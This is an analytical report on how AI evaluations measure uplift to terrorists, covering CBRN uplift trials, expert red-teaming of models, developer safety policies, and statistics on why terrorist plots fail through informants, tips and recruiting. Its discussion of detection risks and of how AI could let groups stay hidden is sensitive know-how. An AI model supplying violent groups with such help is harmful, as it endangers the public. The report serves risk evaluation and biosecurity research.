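# Measuring how much AI helps small violent groups to organize, and not only what it teaches them about weapons

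## What uplift means and what today's evaluations test

Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with AI than with the tools they already have. AI companies and government institutes use it to judge whether a new model could help terrorists, especially with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They mostly test whether a model can teach someone to make such a weapon. A violent group also needs to find reliable members, pay for things, get supplies and avoid police attention. AI might help with some of these tasks too, but few evaluations measure this.

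Baking can illustrate the main terms. Suppose a beginner with a cookbook and a search engine bakes a good loaf four times in ten. That is the baseline, or what the same person could do without the chatbot. If the chatbot's advice raises the rate to six in ten, the uplift is two more good loaves in ten. To measure this properly, a researcher would run an uplift trial by recruiting a few hundred beginners, giving the chatbot to a random half of them, and comparing how often each group bakes a good loaf.

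AI gives technical knowledge uplift when it helps someone understand how to do something, such as when a chatbot explains to a baker why the dough failed to rise. For weapons, this means a better understanding of how to make or use them. The bakery gets organizational capacity uplift if the chatbot also drafts the job advertisement, finds a cheaper flour supplier and draws up the shifts, so that three people can run a shop that used to need five. A violent group's organizational capacity is its ability to recruit and keep members, raise money, obtain and move supplies, plan, coordinate and stay undetected. If AI lets the group operate with fewer people, that reduction counts as part of the uplift.

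Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic ties the word to CBRN risks without defining how to measure uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human.

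Evaluations also use different baselines. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological task using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. The comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models already in circulation, but it cannot show how much either model helps beyond what a search engine offers.

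*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, usefully describes an actor's baseline as the rungs already in place on a ladder. These rungs include money, materials, personnel and access as well as expertise, and AI may add a few more. The danger depends on which rungs are still missing, so the same model can matter very differently to a novice, an expert and a well-equipped organization.

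### Three ways to test a model

Evaluators use three main methods, and each depends on an assumption about the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators usually leave this assumption unstated.

The cheapest method is the automated question set. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biological research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about practical problems in the laboratory. Nobody plays the attacker in these tests, so a high score is alarming only if we assume that a real attacker would know what to ask and could act on the answer. Low scores used to be more informative, because a model that knew less than the experts was unlikely to turn anyone else into one. Luca Righetti, writing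 for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), explains that this reassurance is gone because OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can tell good advice from bad, which a beginner often cannot, so the exercise simulates an attacker with a specialist's judgment. James Zhang notes that the results also depend on which specialists take part and what resources they have.

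Uplift trials involve people directly, on the assumption that an attacker resembles the volunteers and has about as much time and equipment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, combines all three methods in its biological tests, with expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated evaluations. AISI's list of methods is longer and includes agent tasks, in which a model works through a realistic environment by itself.

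### Results on paper and at the bench

Early uplift trials were small and found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Later work on written tasks found considerable uplift.

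The best-known figure comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component. It has checked the scoring by testing selected protocols in a laboratory.

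When the odds of success are 4.7 times as high, the success rate rises by a smaller factor. If 10% of the internet users had succeeded, those odds would mean that about 34% of the AI users did. If 50% of the internet users had succeeded, the figure for the AI users would be about 82%. The uplift is large in both cases.

The same caution applies to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it. That figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about three and a half. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of biology tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI in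 a fixed order. The other 47 could program, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work either with or without AI.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 0.277, against 0.051 for novices without it and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets where a comparison was possible. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 and the novices using AI scored 0.253. In one long virology exercise, AI brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, which left little for a model to find. If they are right, the result again depended on the baseline.

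None of these people had to do any laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether the advantage holds in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks.

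Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), and so did five without it (6.6%).

This was a surprise. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts Hong and colleagues cite were 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial was also less decisive than its size suggests, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with AI still did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pools the tasks, the estimated gain on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

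### Why the written and physical results differ

Written and physical studies measure different outcomes, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing their uplift figures directly. The contrast still needs explaining, and newer models cannot be the reason, because the novice study and the laboratory trial used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

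One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and that written instructions do not convey. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because beginners need to see some things done. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at the biosecurity organization SecureBio say they think people give this explanation too much weight. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience is a poor safeguard.

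The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants with AI as having chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 77 completed the task, so the success rate among those 29 could have been as high as 41%. That figure is an upper bound, partly because the 29 may have been abler than the other participants. Still, much of the failure came from the choice of materials and method, before manual skill mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

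Skill in using AI may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of AI did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyze. UK AISI mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

The laboratory result covers only beginners using mid-2025 models, and a repeat with current models might well find more uplift. Its lesson about method should last, however. A test of written answers can miss obstacles that people face after they have the answer, and a high score on such a test is weak evidence that those obstacles are gone.

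### What the trials leave out about groups

Many of the later obstacles a violent group faces are organizational, and the laboratory trial removed nearly all of them. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and gave each a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from. They list acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory among the things their study excludes. Participants worked alone, with email and messaging blocked, so they didn't have to decide whom to trust, and they had no need to keep their work secret. The researchers did the organizing for the study, which by METR's account cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

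This design was sensible for its purpose. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says it directly addressed a single question, whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. It is a mistake to read the result as an estimate of what AI does for a terrorist group.

Individual success rates do not translate directly to groups. In one task, 12 of 77 participants (about 16%) succeeded. If five such people tried it separately, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 57%. A group can also give each job to whoever is best at it. But it has to find its members and keep them together without attracting attention, and the trial did not test whether AI makes that easier.

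*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes between lone actors and organized groups. It argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their own skill. Organized groups can pool skills and infrastructure to turn the information into operational capacity. This argument is plausible, but none of the three studies above tests it.

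Standard trial methods even make group cooperation harder to study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists spillovers within teams as a threat to valid results, because a participant with AI who helps one without it blurs the comparison. Blocking communication prevents this but also removes the cooperation that a study of groups would need to observe. A few trials have instead had small teams plan attacks on paper.

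### How developers' safety policies describe attackers

Frontier safety policies partly determine which attackers evaluators have in mind. In these policies, developers publish rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. James Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the passages on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in twelve developers' policies, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The table sorts seven of these descriptions by the attributes they mention.

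| Developer and policy date | Education or skill | Group | Money or resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | "non-subject matter expert"; undergraduate-level knowledge (cyber) | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree; "expert-backed" | individuals and "relatively small teams" | "moderately resourced"; "well-resourced" | – |
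| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | – | state actors (cyber) | "low to medium resourced"; "well-resourced" | – |
| Magic, July 2024 | non-expert or expert; "talented" computer science undergraduate (cyber) | – | $1 million of computing (cyber) | three months (cyber) |
| Meta, April 2026 | low, moderate or high skill | "small cells"; a "well-resourced group" | "extensive resources" | – |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | from low-skilled to PhD level | – | "well-resourced" (cyber) | – |
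| OpenAI, April 2025 | "basic relevant technical background"; expert | "unilateral actors" (cyber) | – | – |

The policies describe attackers mostly by their education and skill. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in these passages. Only Magic, a small developer of coding models, specifies a sum of money and a length of time, and it does so for a cyberattack. Unlike most, Anthropic and Meta mention teams and cells, but they don't say how many people they mean or what those people can do together. Several policies use the term "well-resourced" without giving a threshold.

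The policies are generally vague in this way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on unmeasurable words like "severe".

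Several policies promise realistic evaluations, but James Zhang points out that realism depends on who the attacker is. For example, there is no right number of attempts to give the model at a problem until someone has specified the attacker's time and money. A person with a free weekend might make five attempts, and a funded team with several months might make a hundred. The size of the group matters too. A developer that worries about small cells but tests volunteers working alone has measured a different attacker from the one in its policy. Zhang wants evaluators to specify six attributes before a test begins, including organizational capacity, money and time horizon as well as the usual technical skill and prior knowledge.

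## Why most terrorist plots fail

The case for measuring organizational help depends on the historical claim that violent groups usually fail because they cannot organize without getting caught, and less often because nobody understood the weapon. Terrorism researchers have counted failed plots for years, mostly to learn which kinds of police work prevent attacks. Their counts support part of the claim, but the results vary a great deal with the definitions used, and some of the plots counted were never likely to hurt anyone.

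### How researchers count failure

Researchers usually sort plots by how they ended. In a foiled plot, someone else stepped in, such as the police, an informant or a worried relative. A failed plot went wrong without outside intervention, for example because the bomb did not explode or the plotters changed their minds. In a completed plot, the attackers carried out their attack, whether or not they achieved what they wanted.

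These categories are ambiguous, so sources can classify the same plot differently. On Christmas Day 2009 a man tried to blow up an airliner and killed nobody. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded this as an attack. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) recorded it as unsuccessful, because it counts a plot as successful only if the attacker killed any of the intended victims or caused significant destruction. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) put it among the executed plots, because the man had attempted the attack.

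The failure rate can change by more than ten percentage points depending on how success is defined. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,201 premeditated property crimes and violent plots by American extremists. The extremists used a weapon in 42.8% of them, so 57% failed by that measure. They achieved their immediate aim, such as killing the person they meant to assassinate, in just over 30%, so almost 70% failed by that one.

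Jensen and colleagues also say in their summary that 70% of plots fail, but that figure comes from a different analysis. Each record in it is one person's part in one violent plot, so a conspiracy of six people can count six times. Their breakdown by type of plot implies a failure rate of about 65% if each violent plot counts once.

The choice of which plots to count affects the share foiled even more. Strom and colleagues left out small attacks on property, including more than 135 by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Of the 86 plots that remained, the authorities foiled 68, or 79%. Including the property attacks would lower that share to about 31%.

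Jensen and colleagues found the same contrast within a single data set, where most mass-casualty plots failed but most property crimes did not. Attackers used their weapon in 76.5% of property crimes, 51.6% of plots against fewer than four people and 27.9% of mass-casualty plots, meaning those aimed at four or more. Only 9.1% of the mass-casualty plots killed or injured at least four people.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson of START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, can put one plot in several categories, because police may stop one part of an attack while another part succeeds. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest figures for Europe. The Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU* breaks them down by outcome,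 and Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) gives the figures for the year before.

| Source | Plots covered | Foiled | Failed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | 1,201 property crimes and violent plots in the US, 1990–2021 | about 50% | about 8% | 43% |
| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots against US targets, meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage, 1999–2009 | 79% | counted as carried out | 21% |
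| START | 121 jihadist plots against the US, 1993–2017 | 82%, wholly or partly | 13%, wholly or partly | 21%, wholly or partly successful |
| Europol | 58 attacks in the EU, 2024 | 33% | 9% | 59% |
| Irish Examiner, from Europol | 45 attacks in the EU, 2025 | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, 1987–2010 | 73% | 14%, including plots called off | none, by design |

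Terrorist plots appear to fail less often in Europe than in the United States, but the mix of attacks explains some of the difference. According to Europol, the authorities foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks in 2025 and four of the five right-wing ones, while perpetrators completed 12 of the 16 other attacks. The European totals also do not follow a single definition of terrorism, because each member state applies its own laws.

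*What Went Wrong* (*Crime & Delinquency*, 2025) compares unsuccessful and completed far-right plots in the United States. It starts from the observation that terrorist plots fail more often than they succeed, and far-right plots there seem to fit that pattern.

### What ended the plots

A single plot can fail for several reasons at once. In January 2006 a group of men planning to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, brought a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop and asked for a copy on DVD. A shop worker saw men in the video firing what looked like automatic rifles and told the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group. Agents watched it for 15 months and made the arrests when two of the men tried to buy machine guns in an informant's apartment.

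The case is fairly typical of Dahl's data. Human sources, meaning informants, undercover agents and tips from the public, helped in 66 of the 89 plots he studied that the authorities or other outsiders had thwarted within the United States. Intercepted communications helped in 11. Dahl concluded that ordinary policing stops more plots than analysis of scattered clues.

He studied only unsuccessful plots, so he could not tell whether informants were just as common in successful ones, a limitation he acknowledges. Jensen and colleagues compared the two. After adjusting for the weapon, the target and other factors, they found that the odds of success were 93% lower when an informant knew about the plot and 92% lower when a bystander had tipped off the police.

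The next table sorts the causes into organizational and technical. The percentages from Jensen and colleagues describe how police first learned of the mass-casualty plots they foiled. Those from START describe the main way jihadist plots were foiled.

| Cause | How often it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from the public or relatives | Jensen and colleagues: 43%; START: 17% | Organizational |
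| Informants and undercover agents | Jensen and colleagues: 25%; START: 29% | Organizational |
| Surveillance | Jensen and colleagues: 2%, plus 10% found through social media; START: 36% | Organizational |
| Police investigating something else | Jensen and colleagues: 14%; START: 4% | Organizational |
| Members leaving, informing or calling it off | Jensen and colleagues: 4% through a member who informed; Dahl: plotters called off 9 of 176 | Organizational |
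| Trouble getting materials | No direct count; START: 30 of 114 plots got no further than seeking weapons or other capabilities | Both |
| Poor planning | No separate count | Both |
| Device failure or mistakes during the attack | Dahl: 15 of 176; Jensen and colleagues: about 8% of all plots | Technical |

The large gap on surveillance is probably due to differences in both the questions and the plots. An investigation may begin with a neighbor's call and end with months of surveillance. American agencies also watched jihadists especially closely after 2001.

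Most of the entries are organizational, partly because of how the term is defined. Organizational capacity includes staying undetected, so any plot that the police discover counts as an organizational failure, even if the plotters were careful and the police were lucky. The table also separates technical causes from organizational ones, although one often leads to the other. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came when a would-be attacker asked an undercover agent or informant to take part. In their example, a man asks a supposed fellow extremist for help getting explosives. He makes an organizational mistake by trusting the wrong person, but he needed to trust someone because he had a technical problem, which was getting the explosives.

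If a model could supply what a plotter is missing, it might also help him avoid the conversation that would have led to his arrest. An uplift test that measures only technical knowledge would miss this second benefit.

Militants are also often poor at practical tradecraft, the political scientist Michael Kenney argues. In one case that Dahl mentions, the 1995 "Bojinka" plot against a dozen airliners came to light because the plotters started a fire in their Manila apartment.

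More recently, in December 2025, the FBI arrested four people in California over an alleged plan to bomb two companies on New Year's Eve. *Anatomy of a Foiled Plot* (Stewart, 2025), an analysis for a security firm, describes a group that had posted calls for violence on a public Instagram account. An FBI informant was part of the plot almost from the beginning, and an undercover FBI employee later helped fill the remaining places on the team. The members talked a lot about security but did not properly check the people they let in. They also had little idea how to build the bombs.

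So the group lacked both kinds of capacity. Stewart worries that a hostile government might have recruited the group before the FBI got there, since amateurs can become dangerous under expert direction. But an expert would not have protected them from the informant without also teaching them to choose their associates better.

### Plots that never reach the technical test

Police often stop a plot before anyone finds out whether the weapon would have worked. START knew the stage of discovery for 114 plots, of which 61 were discovered when the plotters first communicated their intentions. Of those 61, 13 went no further and another 21 ended while the plotters were trying to get weapons or other means of attack. Nobody knows how many of these 34 would otherwise have failed for technical reasons. Counting the causes of failure therefore understates technical obstacles, because detection usually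 ends a plot before they can.

The figures from Jensen and colleagues allow a rough correction. Of every 100 mass-casualty plots, the authorities foiled about 64 before an attempt. The other 36 or so mostly reached one:

- in about 8, the attempt failed;
- in about 19, the attackers used a weapon but killed or injured fewer than four people;
- in about 9, they killed or injured four or more.

Only a quarter of the plots that escaped detection did what the plotters wanted. Some of the others may have fallen short because of a quick police response or luck rather than a lack of skill, but carrying out an attack is clearly a second obstacle after avoiding detection. If AI made every group undetectable and changed nothing else, plots reaching their goal would rise from about 9 in 100 to about 25, assuming the foiled plotters were as competent as those who got through. That would be a terrible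 increase, but three-quarters would still fall short. The assumption about competence is probably too generous, since many of the foiled plotters look less capable.

AI's help with organizing and its help with weapons are worth measuring together, because a group may need both, and the benefit of better concealment depends on what the group can do while hidden.

### How far to trust the counts

The largest distortion probably comes from sting operations, in which undercover officers or informants take part in a plot and sometimes supply fake weapons. In START's data, 12 of the plots discovered at the earliest stage still reached the point of attack, mostly because officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspects to use them. These count as foiled plots that came very close to success, but some of the suspects might never have found a weapon, or even formed a definite plan, without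 the government's help.

Informants have also become more common. They were present in nearly 40% of the cases that Jensen and colleagues recorded for 2011–2021, up from about 23% in the decade before. Over the whole period, the authorities used informants or undercover agents to foil 316 plots. In the extreme case that none of these plots would have existed otherwise, they should be excluded from the count. The share of plots in which the attackers used a weapon would then rise from 43% to about 58%, and most plots would no longer count as failures. The real effect must be smaller because many informants join plots already under way. The Fort Dix group, for example, was training with weapons before the FBI had heard of it.

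Some cases described as terrorist plots were barely plots at all. Dahl describes six men from Lackawanna, New York, who attended an al-Qaeda training camp in 2001. Investigators found no firm evidence that they intended an attack, and most seem to have turned away from violence after they came home. The government nevertheless presented the arrests as a major success. Researchers treat such cases differently. Strom and colleagues excluded hoaxes and acquitted suspects.

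Abandoned plots bias the failure rate in the opposite direction, because they can go unrecorded. If three people talk about an attack, cannot get what they need and drift apart, there may be no arrest and no news story. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters had called off, and he suspects that such plots seem rare mainly because people seldom hear of them. Jensen and colleagues included only plots for which someone was arrested, charged or convicted. Better records of abandoned plots would raise the overall failure rate, and would probably also add cases to the rows for unobtainable materials and departing members, which have the fewest in the table of causes.

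The data may also leave out the most capable groups. Jensen and colleagues cover only people who radicalized in the United States, so their data do not include the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while all the violent attacks they recorded over 32 years killed 573. Researchers who study American plots also have no reason to include Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995. An average across hundreds of mostly amateur plots is weak evidence about the rare groups with money, discipline and trained members, and those groups may account for much of the danger.

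The evidence is also mostly about guns and bombs. Only 7 of the 86 plots in Strom and colleagues' study involved CBRN weapons, and one of those was the 2001 anthrax letters. A more complicated weapon takes longer to prepare and may need more people, so it would probably expose a group to even more risk of detection, as Jensen and colleagues argue about explosives and toxic agents. But with so few cases, nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate for CBRN plots or say which obstacle usually ends them.

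Researchers cannot calculate the net effect of these errors. The safest reading is that plots to kill many people usually fail and that detection stops most of the recorded ones. The exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

### Lone attackers and groups

In most counts, attackers who work alone carry out a larger share of their plots than groups do, as we would expect if other people are the main source of exposure. Strom and colleagues found that individuals carried out nearly 30% of their plots, compared with 16% for groups. Small groups had the lowest rate, at 11% (3 of 28), while large organizations such as al-Qaeda carried out 20%.

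The difference is larger in START's data, where 63% of definite or possible "lone wolves" had at least some success. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson apply the term only to people who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow conspirators or supposed sympathizers. Two-thirds of the plots involved a single attacker, but only 14% involved a lone wolf in this sense. Many people who planned to attack alone were still talking to someone, often an informant.

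Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016), in *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes of Far-Right Terrorism Incidents*, also found that loners were more likely to succeed, as were attackers who used conventional weapons and took fewer preparatory steps. This suggests that loners succeed more often partly because they tend to attempt easier attacks. When Jensen and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the attack and other factors, lone attackers had about twice the odds of success, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

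The records also make lone plotters look more successful than they are. Attacks that are carried out get recorded, but a plan goes unrecorded if someone tells nobody about it and then gives up. A group's abandoned plan is more likely to come to light because several people know about it, and one of them may eventually talk.

In the same analysis, however, each additional connection to other extremists raised the odds of success by 26%, perhaps because connected people can learn from one another. Trying to recruit others for the plot lowered the odds by 82%. A plot with a 50% chance of success without recruitment would have about a 15% chance with it. It makes sense that new recruits are riskier than old friends, but the effect may be exaggerated because trials after foiled plots tend to reveal who approached whom.

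These results both support and weaken the case for measuring organizational capacity. They weaken it because a typical recent attacker has no organization for AI to improve. Lone attackers committed 71% of the crimes that Jensen and colleagues recorded in 2011–2021, up from 38% in 1990–2000. Nearly 98% of the violent plots in the later period involved people not directed by an extremist group. Europol likewise attributes most attacks and plots in 2025 to lone actors or small, self-started cells using fairly simple methods.

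Lone attackers seem to succeed partly because they choose attacks that one person can carry out. More complicated plots need more people, and each additional person makes the plot more likely to be detected. If AI could do the work of some of those people, a complicated plot might become nearly as hard to detect as a simple one. The historical data cannot show whether AI can do this, but they suggest that the number of people a plot requires is worth measuring.

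### Whether motivation is the real limit

Another possible reason terrorists rarely kill many people is that very few people want to. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out that individuals with no organization, little money and hardly any preparation have killed dozens of people, while established groups with far more resources often kill nobody. Only 35% of the more than 19,000 terrorist attacks in a database covering 1968 to 2004 injured anyone. If killing were the main aim, groups should have switched to simpler and deadlier methods long ago.

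Gwern considers whether terrorists have aims other than destruction, such as publicity and the social rewards of belonging to a group. He also argues that almost nobody is willing to give up everything else in life to cause destruction. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, whom Jensen and colleagues cite, say that millions may sympathize with a terrorist organization's goal, but only about one in a thousand of them will act on it.

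At least some American extremists want to kill people and have noticed which methods work. Jensen and colleagues classified 674 of their cases as mass-casualty plots or attacks, and these made up more than half of all cases in the latest decade. The plotters also moved toward simpler methods. Explosives featured in nearly half of the plots in the 2000s and under a third in the 2010s, while guns came to feature in the majority. These extremists are still a tiny number in a country of more than 300 million, so a lack of motivation may well be the main reason attacks are rare, even if a lack of capacity explains why so many attempts fail.

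One formula combines the two explanations. If *N* is the number of groups that attempt an attack in a given period and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *p*. A test of uplift can only estimate the change in *p*. Suppose AI doubles *p* from 5% to 10%. With 100 attempts in a decade, that means five additional successful attacks in the decade, but with two attempts in a decade, it means about one per century. The test result would be the same in both cases, so evaluators also need an estimate of *N* to judge how much a given uplift matters.

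The two quantities may also affect each other. Some people who would like to carry out a large attack presumably don't try because they think it is hopeless, and they might change their minds if it became easier. Gwern's argument is also a reason to worry about help with complicated plots. If some groups insist on spectacular attacks for publicity, they will not switch to a simpler method when the difficult one proves too hard, and they would gain most from assistance.

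Motivation is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Hong and colleagues paid the novices in their laboratory trial, but members of a real cell are not paid to continue and may get frightened, lose interest or quarrel. A trial with paid volunteers could therefore overestimate what most violent groups would achieve with the same model, unless it also estimates how many people would have given up.

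## How secrecy limits what a violent group can organize

When a violent group advertises for recruits, writes down who does what or audits the results, as a company would, each step leaves evidence or brings in another person who might talk. As a result, few violent groups are well organized, even among those with plenty of money and volunteers. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines how such groups control their members and whether their methods create weaknesses that governments can exploit.

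### Why control costs secrecy

Shapiro's argument starts with leaders delegating planning, fundraising and recruitment because they cannot do everything themselves. They also need to limit the violence, because killing too many people, or the wrong ones, can hurt their cause as much as doing too little.

Leaders of violent groups often rely on people whose aims differ from their own. Shapiro's *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008) gives several reasons. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than their leaders find useful. Members in hiding know less about how the public is reacting, and isolation can lead a cell to value action for its own sake. In 2005, leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to be more careful about whom it killed, or people would "start fighting us in the streets". In Indonesia, a leader of one faction of Jemaah Islamiyah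 asked a commander in the same organization for men, money and explosives. The commander refused, saying, "I have a different understanding of jihad than he does."

Members also quarrel about money. *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) quotes a memo from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander reprimands an explosives expert over travel expenses. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

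Leaders respond much as other managers do, by asking for reports and receipts and punishing people who misbehave. They need some record of the past because they can't tell from a single failed attack whether the operative was lazy or just unlucky. Leaders also get killed or captured, and the group then loses whatever they have not passed on.

But these records also help the police. In 1986 French police found a large cache of documents belonging to the Basque group ETA in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them in raids that damaged the group. ETA kept using paperwork, and when French police caught one of its top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure.

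A violent group may struggle to employ only trustworthy people, who need less supervision, because few people are willing to become terrorists and recruiting more of them is risky. Shapiro and Siegel model a leader who must choose from a small, fixed pool of operatives. If the leader always used the best one, that person would have little reason to keep making an effort. The leader may therefore sometimes do better by using a less committed operative, but this works as an incentive only if the leader and the operatives remember what happened before.

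The dilemma can arise even when the leader and the operative agree. In Shapiro's 2008 model, the leader knows the politically best target, *θ*, and the operative does not. The operative would prefer *θ* − *d*, where *d* measures how far their preferences differ. The leader can send a message about *θ*, but this raises the risk that the government will identify the group, even if *d* is zero and the operative would follow instructions. If *d* is large, the operative also has reason to doubt what the leader says.

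To see how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups active since 1880. Fifty-seven described significant conflicts between leaders and members, and 65 described at least three levels of authority. Twenty-five mentioned records that could have helped the authorities catch members or disrupt the group. Such records were probably more common than that, since few people describe paperwork in their memoirs. Still, the evidence mostly concerns established organizations. Four old friends planning one attack have less need to keep records, so the dilemma should matter most to groups that try to grow.

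### What each new member adds and risks

A new member can bring skill, labor, money or contacts, but can also inform on the group, boast to a friend or make a careless mistake. *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure* (Kilberg, 2012) describes the structure of terrorist groups as a compromise between efficiency and security. *Assessing the Terrorist Threat* (Volders, 2016) argues that adding members and formal structure creates weaknesses that increasingly offset the benefits.

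The risk of exposure can grow quickly as a group adds members. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that a plot with *n* members stays secret is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 81% for four members and 54% for twelve. If four people who stay hidden would succeed 20% of the time, twelve who stay hidden would need to succeed about 30% of the time, or one and a half times as often, to have the same overall chance.

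Real risks are not independent, and the result changes a lot with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Four members stay secret | Twelve members stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each member independently has a 5% chance of exposing the plot | 81% | 54% |
| All members share one weakness, which has a 5% chance of exposing everyone | 95% | 95% |
| Each pair of members independently adds a 1% chance of exposure | 94% | 52% |
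| Risk depends on time, and twelve people finish three times as fast as four | 81% | 81% |

The third row describes a group in which every member deals with every other. Four people form 6 pairs and twelve people form 66, so the risk rises much faster than the number of members. Dividing the group into cells reduces the number of pairs but makes it harder for leaders to know what is going on. The last row shows that extra members may not add risk if they shorten the plot enough, though it ignores the danger of recruiting them.

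The calculation also treats members as equally risky. Suppose three old friends each have a 1% chance of exposing a plot and a new recruit has a 17% chance. The average is still 5%, and the plot stays secret about 81% of the time, almost the same as when every member has a 5% chance. Without the recruit, it would stay secret 97% of the time. Recruiting was strongly associated with failure among American plots, so whether a group can avoid bringing in strangers may matter more than how many people it can do without.

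### Whether larger groups are deadlier

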